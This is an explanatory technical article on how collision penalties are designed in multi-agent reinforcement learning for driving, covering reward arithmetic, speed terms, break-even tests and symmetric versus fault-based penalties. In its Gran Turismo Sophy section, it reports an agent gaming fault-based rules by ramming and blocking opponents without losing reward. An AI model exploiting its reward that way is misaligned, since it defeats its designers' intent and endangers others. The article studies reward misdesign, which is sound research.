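# Collision penalties in multi-agent reinforcement learning for driving

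## How cars learn to drive together, and what a collision penalty does

In multi-agent reinforcement learning for driving, many simulated cars share a road, and each learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A collision penalty is an amount subtracted from a car's reward when that car touches another. It lets researchers discourage crashes without writing rules for who should brake, who should go first or how much room to leave.

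Suppose two such cars approach a gap between parked vehicles from opposite ends, and the gap is wide enough for only one. Neither slows, their sides touch, and the simulator subtracts 0.75 from each car's reward. If one had waited two seconds, both would have passed without touching, and each would have earned a reward of 1 at its destination. The example is invented, but the two amounts come from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), who trained cars on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of real traffic recordings.

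### From one crash to a changed driver

Their simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, a car receives an observation of its own speed and size, the direction and distance of its goal, nearby road edges and lanes, and the positions, headings and speeds of other cars within 50 metres. The observation doesn't include other cars' destinations, so at the gap each car has information about an oncoming vehicle but not about whether it will stop. The car then chooses one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles. The simulator moves every car and calculates each car's reward for that step, which is usually zero. A car gets 1 for coming within two metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road.

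What the car learns to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all its later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that Cornelisse and colleagues set to 0.99. A car that arrives after 40 steps has a return of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. If it first waits 20 steps at the gap, its return is about 0.55. If it scrapes the other car once at step 10 but still arrives at step 40, the discounted penalty of 0.68 reduces its return to about −0.01. Waiting lowers the return by 0.12 and crashing lowers it by 0.68, so a car that estimates both accurately would wait.

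The discount factor also affects how much a car loses by crashing, because it determines how much later rewards count. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in Gigaflow, a very fast simulator built at Apple, with a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 97% of its value there, compared with 37% in the first set-up. If a crash prevents a car from earning later rewards, the car therefore loses much more in Gigaflow than in the first set-up.

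A policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. In these systems it is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible action, and the car picks one at random using those probabilities. Early in training, a car at the gap sometimes brakes and sometimes accelerates by chance, which lets the training algorithm compare the results.

The baseline for this comparison is the value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward a driver can expect from its present situation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined their value function by placing an imaginary car at every point along a stretch of road where another vehicle was moving at 36 km/h. The estimate was low for a stationary car just ahead of the moving vehicle. As they raised the imaginary car's speed, the low-value zone shifted to the space behind the vehicle, where a fast car would run into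 it. Because the estimate falls before any contact, a penalty applied at the moment of impact also discourages the approach that led to it.

Both groups train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced as a simpler and more stable member of the family of policy-gradient methods. All methods of this family adjust the network so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more probable. The basic quantity is the difference between what happened and what the value function V predicted:

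δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

Suppose V is 0.5 as the car nears the gap. If it brakes, it receives no reward and ends up in a situation worth 0.55, so δ is about +0.04. In another trial, it accelerates into the oncoming car, receives a reward of −0.75 and ends up in a situation worth 0.4, so δ is about −0.85. PPO combines these differences over the following steps into an estimate of the action's advantage. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

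PPO adds a limit on how much the policy can change in one round of learning. The algorithm trains on each batch of experience several times, and without a limit, an update can ruin a working policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If braking had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in that round brings no further gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy scoring 0 and the best result on each task scoring 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. After each round, the cars drive under the new policy to collect the next batch of experience.

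Most driving is uneventful, and the policy learns almost nothing from uneventful steps because their advantage is near zero. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded about 80% of their samples, which more than doubled training speed and focused training on moments where the chosen action made a measurable difference.

### When everyone on the road is learning

So far, the oncoming car could have been following a fixed policy. If it is learning too, the value of braking at the gap depends on a policy that changes from one round to the next. Each car maximises its own return and treats the others as part of its environment. *CounterPlay* (2026) models this as a partially observable Markov game, in which each driver has its own partial view and reward function, and the drivers' joint actions determine what happens next.

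The figures from the gap show what sort of game this is. In the table, if both cars wait, they are assumed to keep waiting until the episode ends at nine seconds.

| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −0.01 each | first 0.67, second 0.55 |
| **First car waits** | first 0.55, second 0.67 | 0 each |

In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Here the sum of the two returns ranges from −0.02 to 1.22. Both cars do badly if they crash or sit facing each other, so they share an interest in avoiding both outcomes, but their interests conflict over who goes first. A game with this mixture is general-sum. Cornelisse and colleagues describe driving as "likely general-sum", whereas most of the well-known successes of self-play came in variants of zero-sum games.

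The outcome in the bottom right-hand cell occurs in practice. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. When their car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met oncoming traffic, both vehicles braked before touching, then did nothing to resolve the situation. CARLA's own software, which was not a learner, controlled the other vehicle, so this was a failure to cope with an unfamiliar partner as much as a failure of the incentive.

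### One network, separate rewards

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained drive the other vehicles. Cornelisse and colleagues use one policy to control up to 64 cars in a scene, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use one to control up to 150. This is efficient because one network computes the actions of all the cars together and learns from all their experience. The surrounding traffic also improves as the policy does. *TerraTransfer* (2026), another self-play system, pools every car's experience, and the interactions each car encounters change with the policy.

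Cars that share one network can still be trained on separate rewards. The network receives each car's own observation, so at the gap it may compute different actions for the car on the left and the car on the right. In training, the advantage for the left-hand car's braking counts only the rewards that car later received. The two seconds its braking saved the other car are credited to the other car's actions instead. To give the cars a common reward, the designer would have to add their rewards together before computing the advantages.

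Separate rewards can nevertheless produce orderly traffic. In one Gigaflow test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one, and the same policy drove every car. After 10⁸ transitions (a transition is one car moving one step), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10⁹, they drove forward and avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past the obstruction. Merging appeared at about 5 × 10⁹, although cars in the leftmost lane still usually failed. At 10¹¹, every car got through without incident in all 100 trials. Reliable merging therefore took perhaps a hundred times as much experience as avoiding collisions. The test does not isolate the effect of the collision penalty, because the cars also earned rewards for reaching waypoints and keeping to their lanes.

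### What a designer has to choose

A collision penalty involves three separate decisions.

The effect of a collision penalty depends partly on its size relative to everything else the car can gain or lose. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, relay an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks a car's path and the car loses a little reward for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, those small losses add up to more than the collision penalty, and the car loses less by driving into the obstacle.

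The designer must also decide which vehicles to penalize. A symmetric penalty applies to every vehicle in the crash, whoever caused it, as in the example of the gap. A fault-based penalty applies only to the vehicle judged to have caused the crash, so it requires a rule for assigning fault. A team penalty lowers the reward of all learning vehicles, including those far from the crash.

Methods also differ in what happens to the cars after a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues let them drive on. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) halts the offending car where it is, so that it becomes an obstacle for the rest. Sisask and colleagues end the car's run if its driver has a high enough collision weight. This choice changes the incentive even when the deduction stays the same. The car in the earlier example had an expected future reward of 0.5 as it neared the gap, and δ was −0.85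 if it crashed and drove on. If the crash removes the car, the next situation has a value of zero and δ becomes −1.25. With removal and no deduction, δ is −0.5, because the car loses its expected future reward.

### Scripted traffic and the measures of success

Researchers often test a trained policy among vehicles that do not learn. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a fixed formula for following the car ahead:

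acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

In this formula, v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front, s* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ (unrelated to the δ above) is usually 4. On an empty road, a slow vehicle accelerates at nearly a, and the acceleration falls to zero as it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to half the safety margin, the last term equals 4 and the vehicle brakes at 3a or harder. An IDM vehicle has no reward, so a collision penalty cannot change how it drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) objects that such traffic is predictable and cooperative, and that a policy can look robust only because it has adapted to this one formula.

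The collision rate, one of three measures that recur in the results, is either the share of cars that touched another vehicle or the share of test scenes in which this happened. The rate depends on which cars or scenes are counted. Cornelisse and colleagues report 0.44% on 10,000 unseen scenes, averaging the share of colliding cars per scene, but that average includes many cars that start right beside their goals and hardly have to move.

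The at-fault rate counts only crashes that the evaluation's rules attribute to the tested vehicle, so it can be far lower than the overall collision rate. The Gigaflow policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes (about 0.42%) of Waymax, a simulator built on the Waymo recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 187 and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the IDM traffic, such as swerving into the tested car, and 41.7% to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping. They judged the remaining five, about 0.01% of scenes, to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing their own system, though they published videos of the collisions. A policy trained with a symmetric penalty can still be evaluated by fault, so an at-fault rate doesn't show whether the training penalty depended on fault.

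Goal completion is the share of cars that reach their destination in the time allowed, or on long routes the fraction of the route covered. Collision figures are hard to interpret without it, because a car that never moves rarely hits anything. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a policy that keeps every vehicle stationary on a Waymo benchmark for realistic traffic. It scored 0.947 on the collision component, which measures resemblance to the recorded traffic, matching their trained drivers to three decimals. The Tartu policy shows the same problem to a lesser degree. On one set of CARLA routes, its better model had a lower score for collisions with vehicles than Gigaflow (0.02 against 0.07), but it covered only 84% of the route on average, compared with Gigaflow's 97%, partly because it got stuck. Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark accounts for both safety and progress by multiplying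 the outcomes, so an at-fault collision, a departure from the road or an unreached goal each reduces the score for that scene to zero.

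## How large the deduction is and how it depends on speed

In the benchmark of Distelzweig and colleagues, one at-fault collision reduces a scene's score to zero. Training rewards subtract only a finite amount for a crash, which the car may be able to earn back by making progress. The same deduction can therefore be severe or trivial, depending on how much reward the scheme gives for driving.

### A fixed deduction

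The simplest rule subtracts the same amount for every collision. Cornelisse and colleagues subtract 0.75 for a collision and add 1 for reaching the goal. Without discounting, a car that crashes once and then reaches the goal gets a total of 0.25, compared with 0 for a car that never moves. If the only way to the goal led through another vehicle, the car would get a higher total by hitting it than by staying still.

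Discounting changes this result because earlier events carry more weight. In the gap example, the car crashed 30 steps before it arrived and finished with a return of −0.01, slightly worse than standing still. A car that still reaches its goal has a positive return if it crashes less than about 29 steps, or 2.9 seconds, before arrival.

This doesn't make crashing the best choice at the gap, where waiting two seconds gave a return of 0.55. The deduction only has to exceed what the car would lose by taking the best alternative, and a short wait lowers the return by 0.12. The deduction is too small when a car is almost at its goal and something blocks the way for the rest of the nine-second scene, because waiting then gives a return of 0 and scraping past gives more.

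### Two ways of adding speed

Under a fixed deduction, a touch at walking pace costs as much as a crash at 70 km/h. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made the charge grow with speed:

collision reward = −(α + 0.1|v|)

Here v is the car's own speed in metres per second, and α is a weight between 0 and 3. Gigaflow draws α at random for each car in each episode and includes it in the car's observation. This technique, called reward conditioning, lets one policy learn many driving styles. Reaching a waypoint or the final goal earns a reward of 1. Distelzweig and colleagues use the same collision formula.

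Sisask and colleagues modelled their rewards on Gigaflow's, but their collision formula is different:

collision reward = −C(1 + 0.1v)

The weight C lies between 0 and 1, and a waypoint gives a reward of 0.25. C multiplies every term in the second formula but does not multiply the speed term in the first. The table gives the resulting penalties for one collision.

| Rule | Weight | At 0 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
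|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | none | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| α + 0.1v | 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| α + 0.1v | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 2.05 |
| α + 0.1v | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C(1 + 0.1v) | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C(1 + 0.1v) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the Tartu scheme, a driver with C = 1 that crashes at 10 m/s loses 2.0, the value of eight waypoints. A car receives at most eight waypoints per route, spaced about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so the penalty equals the reward for about 40 seconds of driving. A driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1 in the same crash, or about two seconds' worth of progress. A driver with C = 0 receives no penalty for crashing at any speed.

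Gigaflow has no such driver, except among cars that are barely moving. Even with α = 0, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 1.0, equal to the reward for reaching a goal. The separate speed term also narrows the differences between drivers. For their test traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues define an aggressive style with α = 0.2 and a cautious one with α = 3, a fifteenfold difference. Their crash penalties are 1.2 and 4.0 at 10 m/s, a ratio of about 3.3, and 2.2 and 5.0 at 20 m/s, a ratio of about 2.3. Under the Tartu formula, a fifteenfold difference in C remains fifteenfold at every speed. That formula suits a designer who wants some truly reckless drivers in the training traffic, while Gigaflow's ensures that every moving car is penalized for crashing.

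A larger weight doesn't always produce more careful driving. Sisask and colleagues also apply their formula to the road border, with a separate weight, and counted how often cars hit the border in the last tenth of training. Drivers with very low weights hit it more often. Above a weight of about 0.25, the frequency was flat, even though the deduction at the top of the range was four times as large as at 0.25. At 10 m/s, a weight of 0.25 means a deduction of 0.5, equal to the reward for two waypoints. Sisask and colleagues suggest that only drivers with very low weights have much to gain by touching the border. Once the deduction exceeds that gain, raising it further changes little. The threshold could be different for collisions between cars, because other cars move and their drivers can misjudge gaps.

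### One charge or many

These figures assume that a car receives the penalty once per collision. But both formulas define the reward for a single simulation step, and contact can last several steps. Gigaflow detects collisions but doesn't simulate their physics, so no impact pushes overlapping cars apart. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not state whether a car that remains in contact receives the penalty again at the next step.

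Distelzweig and colleagues' simulator removes a car when it collides, which implies that the car is penalized only once. In the Tartu scheme, a crash ends the run of any driver with C of at least 0.5, so that driver is also penalized once. Sisask and colleagues do not specify the rule for drivers with a lower C.

Applying the deduction at every step of overlap, rather than once, could make the total much larger. If a car 4.5 metres long drives straight through a parked car of the same length, the two overlap for 9 metres of travel. At 10 m/s this takes 0.9 seconds, or three Gigaflow steps, and with α = 3, three deductions of 4.0 total 12. At 5 m/s the overlap lasts six steps, and six deductions of 3.5 total 21. The slower collision has the larger total because the car spends longer inside the other one. Repeated deductions would therefore reverse the effect of the speed term in any simulator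 where cars can pass through each other.

Deducting the penalty at every step of an overlap would also change which drivers count as reckless. The Tartu simulator takes steps of 0.1 seconds, so the same overlap at 10 m/s lasts nine steps. A driver with C = 0.05 would lose 0.9 instead of 0.1, which is more than the reward for three waypoints. The calculations below assume the penalty is deducted once per collision.

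### Braking when a crash is certain

The speed term matters most when a car can no longer avoid the crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s when another vehicle pulls out 20 metres ahead. At 5 m/s², the hardest braking Gigaflow allows, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop. Braking can't prevent the collision, but it reduces the impact speed from 15 m/s to 5 m/s.

Under Gigaflow's formula, braking reduces the penalty by 1.0, whatever the value of α. For a Tartu driver with C = 1, braking also reduces it by 1.0, equal to the reward for four waypoints, but with C = 0.05 the reduction is only 0.05. Braking has the higher return in each case, so PPO makes it more likely in such situations.

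A fixed deduction does not favour a gentler impact, because the car loses 0.75 whether or not it brakes before the crash. Braking delays the deduction by about two thirds of a second, and discounting makes a later deduction slightly smaller. But if the car drives on after the crash, braking also delays its arrival at the goal, and the two effects roughly cancel.

The speed term should also help before a policy has learned to brake in time. An untrained policy that brakes too late still hits the other car, and a fixed penalty is the same as if it had not braked at all. With a speed term, each metre per second the car loses before impact raises the return, so even failed attempts push the policy towards braking earlier.

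Both formulas are crude measures of harm. They use the car's own speed, so a car at 15 m/s gets the same penalty for running into the back of a vehicle doing 13 m/s as for hitting a wall. The penalties also grow linearly with speed, whereas a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. The penalty rose much more steeply with speed in LeTS-Drive, an older system for driving through crowds (Cai and colleagues, 2019). It subtracted 1000(v² + 0.5) for a collision, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021). Slowing from 15 to 5 m/s before impact cuts that penalty by 89%, compared with 22% under Gigaflow's formula with α = 3.

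### How many kilometres per crash

Knox and colleagues wanted a way to judge the size of a collision penalty without training anything. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, studied ten in detail, and could judge the penalty this way in nine. Eight groups told them how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably.

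Their first check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, yet seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Another, by Chen and colleagues (2019), added the car's speed in metres per second every tenth of a second and subtracted 10 for a collision. At 5 m/s, the car made up for that deduction in two steps, or 0.2 seconds. Crashing halfway returned about 600, and staying parked returned −50.

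The second check, the indifference-point test, adds a successful trip and asks how often a car may crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. Write G for the total reward of a trip, without discounting, and p for the probability of success. Driving and parking are worth the same when

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash at the break-even point:

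p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The numerator is what a crash loses compared with staying at home, and the denominator is what a successful trip gains. Adding 0.5 to this ratio, for the half-finished trip that ends in the crash, and multiplying the sum by the route length gives kilometres per collision. A higher figure means a stricter reward.

One of the two rewards that passed the first check came from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross intersections. It gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. A four-second crossing returned 0.8, a crash halfway returned −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit returned −1. Compared with waiting, the crash lost 9.1 and the successful crossing gained 1.8, a ratio of about five. A crossing was about 20 metres long, so the break-even point was 0.11 km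 per collision. A policy that crashed more often than that would have scored worse than a parked car.

The waiting penalty (−0.01 per step) accounts for part of this leniency. Without it, a parked car would return 0, a crash would lose 10 and a successful crossing would gain 1. The break-even point would then be about 0.21 km, nearly twice as strict, with the same collision penalty.

LeTS-Drive was the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. (Knox and colleagues print its crash return as −515.71, which omits the speed term. Including that term gives about −2,342, which matches their published result.) For comparison, they roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by assuming 37 times the crash risk of sober drivers that age. A policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would still have broken even under the LeTS-Drive reward.

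### Whether current rewards pass

The same arithmetic applies to the rewards from 2025 and 2026. The figures below assume a crash at 10 m/s and route lengths of 100 metres for a Waymo scene, 400 metres for eight Tartu waypoints and 1 km for a Gigaflow trip with a single goal. They ignore discounting and the small rewards for lane-keeping and comfort.

| Reward | Success | Crash | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
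| Cornelisse and colleagues, car drives on | 1 | 0.25 | none: crashing beats parking |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, α = 0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.2 km per collision |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, α = 3 | 1 | −4 | 0.45 km per collision |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.4 km per collision |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, α = 3, if a crash ends the trip | 1 | −4 | 4.5 km per collision |

In the Tartu scheme, drivers with C below 0.5 continue after a crash. If they are penalized for only one crash and finish the route, they keep at least half of the route's value, so half of all the drivers in training fail even the first check.

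Human drivers travel much farther between crashes than any of these break-even distances, even by the lower of the two benchmarks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite. The American average is one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, while the figure for human ride-hail driving in San Francisco is one crash per 24,800 km. The choice of benchmark still matters a great deal, because the two differ by a factor of 33.

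If a 1 km trip earns 1 and parking earns 0, the penalty needed to pass is about 24,800 using the San Francisco figure and about 829,000 using the national one. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, which gives ratios of a similar order. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which is 580,000 times as much as a trip worth $20.

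Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection that a car trained with such a penalty may learn not to drive at all. They propose starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well.

A reward function can fail this test and still produce a car that rarely crashes. The test compares driving with parking, but during training the choice is mostly between different ways of driving. If a car can avoid a crash by giving up a second or two of progress, avoiding it earns more reward even when the penalty is modest. With α = 3, Gigaflow's policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, although driving would have earned more reward than parking even with a crash every 5 km. The size of the penalty matters more when the car must give up a large part of the trip to stay safe, such as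 by refusing to set off in conditions it can't handle.

The 3 million km figure also does not show that the policy is safer than people, because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured it among copies of the same policy, all set to drive cautiously. For that measurement, they removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side to the drivers.

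Their Waymax result looks very different in the same units. Each scene was under 100 metres long, so the policy's 187 collisions work out to at least one every 24 km, and the five counted as its fault to at least one every 880 km. But replaying the human drivers' recorded paths in Waymax produced collisions in 0.61% of scenes, or at least one every 16 km. People don't crash that often on real roads, so much of the simulated rate must come from the test itself, and it can't be compared directly with police or ride-hail figures.

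## Charging both drivers, only the driver at fault, or everyone

Gigaflow's Waymax results depend heavily on whether every collision counts or only those that were the policy's fault. Designers must similarly decide which cars should lose reward after a crash in training.

### Three rules and two crashes

Suppose cars i and j collide while car k drives elsewhere on the same map. Let cᵢ and cⱼ be the deductions that a penalty formula gives for the two cars. A fault rule sets fᵢ to 1 if it attributes the crash to car i and to 0 if it doesn't. Each car's penalty P is then:

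symmetric: Pᵢ = cᵢ, Pⱼ = cⱼ, Pₖ = 0

fault-based: Pᵢ = fᵢcᵢ, Pⱼ = fⱼcⱼ, Pₖ = 0

team: Pᵢ = Pⱼ = Pₖ = cᵢ + cⱼ

The team rule adds the two deductions because a common reward is the sum of all the cars' rewards.

In a rear-end crash, car j has stopped at a red light and car i runs into it at 10 m/s. In a side-swipe, both cars are doing 15 m/s in neighbouring lanes when car i moves across into car j, which has time to slow down and make room but doesn't. Suppose the fault rule attributes a rear-end crash to the car behind and a side-swipe to the car changing lanes. With Gigaflow's formula and α = 3 for both cars, the losses are:

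| Crash and rule | Car i | Car j | Car k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, symmetric | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Rear-end, fault-based | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rear-end, team | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Side-swipe, symmetric | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Side-swipe, fault-based | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-swipe, team | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Gigaflow uses the symmetric rule, but its speed term penalizes the striking car more, without any judgement of fault. With α = 0.2, the stationary car would lose 0.2 and the striking car 1.2. In the side-swipe, both cars would lose the same amount because their speeds are equal.

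### Why charge a blameless driver

A symmetric penalty requires only a collision detector. It also gives both drivers a reason to avoid the crash, which matters in the side-swipe because either could have prevented it.

Economists have studied this problem in accident law. A standard result is that each party takes efficient care only if it bears all of the extra expected loss that its own carelessness adds. Suppose the side-swipe does 2 units of harm to each car, or 4 in total, and a car that eases off loses 0.1 units in time. The chance of a crash is 10% if neither car eases off, 4% if one does and 1% if both do. The total expected loss for the two cars, including lost time, is 0.40 if neither eases off, 0.26 if one does and 0.24 if both do, so it is best for both to ease off.

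When car i eases off, car j's choice depends on its penalty for a crash. If the penalty is the full 4, easing off lowers car j's expected reward by 0.14 and keeping its speed lowers it by 0.16, so it eases off. If the penalty is only the 2 for its own damage, easing off lowers its expected reward by 0.12 and keeping its speed lowers it by 0.08, so it keeps its speed. The fault-based rule doesn't penalize car j for a crash, so it keeps its speed whatever car i does, and the chance of a crash never falls below 4%.

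In general, let x and y be what the two cars spend on care, p(x, y) the probability of a crash and L the total loss. The combined cost is x + y + p(x, y)L. It is lowest when one more unit of care by either car would reduce the expected loss by exactly one unit:

−L ∂p/∂x = 1 and −L ∂p/∂y = 1

A car that bears only a share s of the loss increases its care x until −sL ∂p/∂x = 1, which is too little care unless s is 1. A symmetric penalty therefore gives the right incentive only if each car's deduction covers the harm to both cars. The team rule meets this condition if cᵢ and cⱼ measure the harm to cars i and j respectively.

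A simulator can subtract the full loss from both drivers' rewards because it doesn't have to compensate either of them. Courts can't easily make both parties bear the full loss, because any compensation one party receives comes from the other.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives that two legal rules create. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. A fault-based penalty resembles negligence, but it gives the other driver different incentives. Under negligence, a victim bears its own loss if the injurer was careful, so the victim also has a reason to take care. In a simulator with a fault-based penalty, a blameless car loses nothing, as if fully compensated, unless the crash also slows or removes it. Shavell also assumed that the legal system has no administrative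 costs, whereas a designer who wants a fault-based penalty needs a way to judge fault.

### Noise and timidity

The case against penalizing both drivers is clearest in a rear-end crash, where car j loses 3.0 for something it could not prevent. Suppose this happens at one red light in a hundred. A well-trained value function already includes the expected loss of 0.03, so the difference δ is about −2.97 when another car hits car j and +0.03 at the other 99 lights. These average to zero, so the penalty has no net effect on the policy over many stops. In a single batch, though, a hit lowers the probability of whatever car j was doing, so training needs more data to average this out.

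A team penalty adds far more noise of this kind. In a Gigaflow world with 150 cars, each two-car crash would reduce the reward of 148 cars that had no part in it. The problem disappears if a single controller drives every car, because there is no need to decide which driver to penalise. *Real-time Cooperative Vehicle Coordination at Unsignalized Road Intersections* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a central coordinator of this kind to maximise traffic flow through a junction.

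The symmetric penalty can also make cars timid, and more data doesn't fix this. If car j can reduce its risk by keeping away from other cars, the penalty rewards it for doing so even when the other cars would be at fault. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* describes the same effect in law. Drivers who must pay for every pedestrian they injure take due care, but they also drive only when the benefit exceeds their expected payments, which is efficient if the payments match the harm. If a designer sets the penalty too high, the car drives too little or avoids traffic altogether.

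### What Gran Turismo Sophy's designers tried

Both problems, timidity under a symmetric penalty and aggression under a fault-based one, appeared during the development of Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent built to race champion players of a PlayStation game. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, rewarded it mainly for progress along the track. They also rewarded it for closing on or passing nearby opponents and penalized it when opponents gained on it. The game signalled to the agent when two cars touched but did not assign blame, which human stewards do in competitions.

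Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes a racing agent whose designers began by deducting reward for any collision, whoever caused it. In tests against expert players, the agent sometimes braked near opponents or gave way when they approached. To show the effect more clearly, the designers trained another agent with a very large deduction. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

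They then tried to penalize only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a classifier for fault, so they wrote rules by hand, based partly on conversations with stewards. Under every version, the agent found ways to hit opponents without losing reward. Just over a week before its first public race in July 2021, it was pushing cars out of the way and blocking those that tried to pass. Testers warned that the stewards would disqualify it.

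The final design combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for contact that was probably the agent's fault:

P = w₁[any contact] + w₂[hit the car ahead]·|vᵢ − vⱼ|² + w₃[unsporting contact]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, and the designers tuned the weights by hand. They used the w₃ term only on the fast Sarthe circuit, where "unsporting" meant hitting a car from behind or side-swiping it on a straight, or any collision in a bend unless an opponent had run into the agent from behind. In a rear-end crash on one of Sarthe's straights, the striking car loses all three amounts and the struck car loses only w₁. The w₂ term depends on the difference in speed between the cars, so the w₂ penalty is 25 times as large for a difference of 10 m/s as for one of 2 m/s, however fast both cars are going.

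With this design, the agent could no longer hit a car without a penalty, and the basic penalty was low enough that it still raced closely. The four human drivers won the July event 86–70 and received one collision infraction, while the four Sophy cars received two and a warning. Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. At Sarthe in October, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to show whether Sophy drove more or less cleanly than people.

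Sony AI says its agents stopped being timid partly because the penalty changed, but also because they drove better around other cars and trained against better-chosen opponents. Agents trained against opponents that often caused accidents learned to stay away from other cars and became uncompetitive. A penalty that applies to both drivers can therefore make agents more or less timid, depending on how often other drivers cause crashes.

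Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties more directly by training versions of the October agent without some or all of them. They raced these versions against copies of the original in teams of four. The agent became notably more aggressive as they removed penalties, and test drivers and stewards judged all of these versions much too unsportsmanlike.

Later work on racing has focused on other problems. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) presents an agent that consistently beats the built-in drivers of Gran Turismo 7, but this doesn't show whether human racers would find its driving fair. In road driving, Gigaflow has gone back to penalizing every car in a crash, with no extra terms for fault.

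### Fault rules on ordinary roads

Sophy's behaviour probably makes fault rules look more dangerous than they would be on a road, because Sophy was rewarded directly for getting ahead of its opponents. A car on a road gains little from another car's misfortune, though it does gain time by refusing to give way.

A fault rule might blame a crash at the gap between parked vehicles on whichever car entered second. This would settle who goes first, which a symmetric penalty leaves open. But the first car would lose nothing if the other failed to stop, provided it could drive on after the crash. In the earlier example, its return would be 0.67 with or without a crash. It would have no reason to brake for a driver that had misjudged the gap, and a new reason to speed up on the approach.

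Similarly, a rule that always blames the car behind lets the car in front brake sharply without penalty. In a race, a driver could do this deliberately to put the car behind at fault. In ordinary traffic, carelessness is more likely. For example, a driver might brake late for a turn because the driver behind would be blamed for a collision.

Nakka, Chalaki and Malikopoulos (2021), in *A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used position to decide which car to penalise when cars merge onto a highway. If the gap between two cars falls below half a metre, the car behind loses 20 divided by the gap in metres at each step, and the car in front loses nothing. The same rule applies to cars from different roads in the merging zone, and penalises the car farther from the exit. At a gap of 0.4 metres the penalty is 50 per step, while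 the reward for driving fast is at most 1 per step.

They also ended the episode for every car after a collision and gave every car a bonus if all of them merged safely. A leading car that braked recklessly could therefore lose reward even though the fault rule never penalized it. In a demonstration with one car on each road and equal starting speeds, the car on the ramp slowed down and let the other go first. Nakka and colleagues did not compare this scheme with a symmetric penalty, so it isn't clear how much the fault rule contributed.

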